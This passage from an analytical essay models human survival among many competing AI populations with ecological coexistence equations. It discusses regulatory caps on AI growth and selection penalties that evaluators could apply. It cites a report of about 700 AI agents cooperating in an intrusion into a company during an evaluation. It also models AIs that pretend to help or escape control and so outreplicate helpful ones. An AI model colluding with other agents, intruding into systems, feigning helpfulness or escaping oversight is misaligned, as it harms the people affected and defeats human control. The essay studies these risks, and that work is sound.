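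Feasibility also does not measure how many people remain. With five AIs the community is feasible, and the outcome counts as coexistence, even though the human population is only 14% of the size it would reach alone.

The method's most serious weakness for this question is holding the interactions fixed. With five AIs, humans would also disappear if each AI's effect on humans rose from 0.40 to 0.44, or if the AIs' effect on each other fell from 0.30 to 0.25. Nobody could measure either coefficient precisely enough to rule out such a change.

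The structural approach is the most informative of the four for human survival among many AIs if it measures only the human margin, because it shows which changes would remove humans and how large they would have to be. It should include changes in interactions as well as in growth rates. The invasion test is better for judging recovery from a disaster, and persistence time becomes important once the margin is negative or very small.

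### Where the analogy fails

The model leaves out the fact that people design and copy AIs. A designer can change an AI's effect on humans directly, for example by running it on power that nobody else could have used. A company can also restore a deleted AI from a stored file, as a plant returns from seeds in the soil, but nothing similar would bring back humanity. An ecologist would want to protect every species in the community, but here losing humans matters far more than losing any AI.

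Competition coefficients are also supposed to change much more slowly than AIs do. Ecologists already object to treating interactions as fixed when rainfall changes from year to year. AI developers replace their models within months, and a new model may use different resources, do different jobs or depend less on people. Coefficients estimated for this year's AIs might be a poor guide to next year's, so tracking how the coefficients change would make more sense than calculating a precise equilibrium.

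The toy model assumes that AIs compete with each other, but they may cooperate. According to METR's August 2026 report, about 700 agents did so when they joined an intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation at OpenAI. Cooperation would remove humans' main protection in the model. If AIs helped each other with strength 0.1 instead of limiting each other with strength 0.3, humans would still grow at a rate of 0.11 when rare among two AIs, but would shrink at a rate of 0.5 among three.

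Humans, unlike plants, can make rules. In the toy model, a rule that lowered every AI's growth rate by 25% or held total AI abundance below 2.5 would keep humans in the community regardless of the number of AIs. Limiting the number of AI populations would also work, but the limit would be harder to define because one company could run several specialised AIs that each count as a separate competitor.

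Such rules work only if people can enforce them and can tell which AIs comply. Lo and Zhao consider a penalty that reduces the replication of AIs that evaluators judge to be unhelpful. In their example, helping people reduces an AI's replication by 10%, pretending to help by 15%, and escaping control by 20%, while evaluators misjudge one AI in ten. Selection then favours real helpfulness only if the penalty reduces replication by between about 12% and 56%. Below that range, AIs that ignore people replicate more than helpful ones. Above it, mistaken penalties reduce the replication of helpful AIs so much that AIs that pretend to help replicate more.

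The effect also fades if people lose control. Suppose humans then treat helpful and unhelpful AIs alike, helping reduces an AI's replication by 5% per generation, and AIs go through 50 generations in one human generation. The ratio of helpful to unhelpful AIs would then fall to about 8% of its previous value within one human generation.
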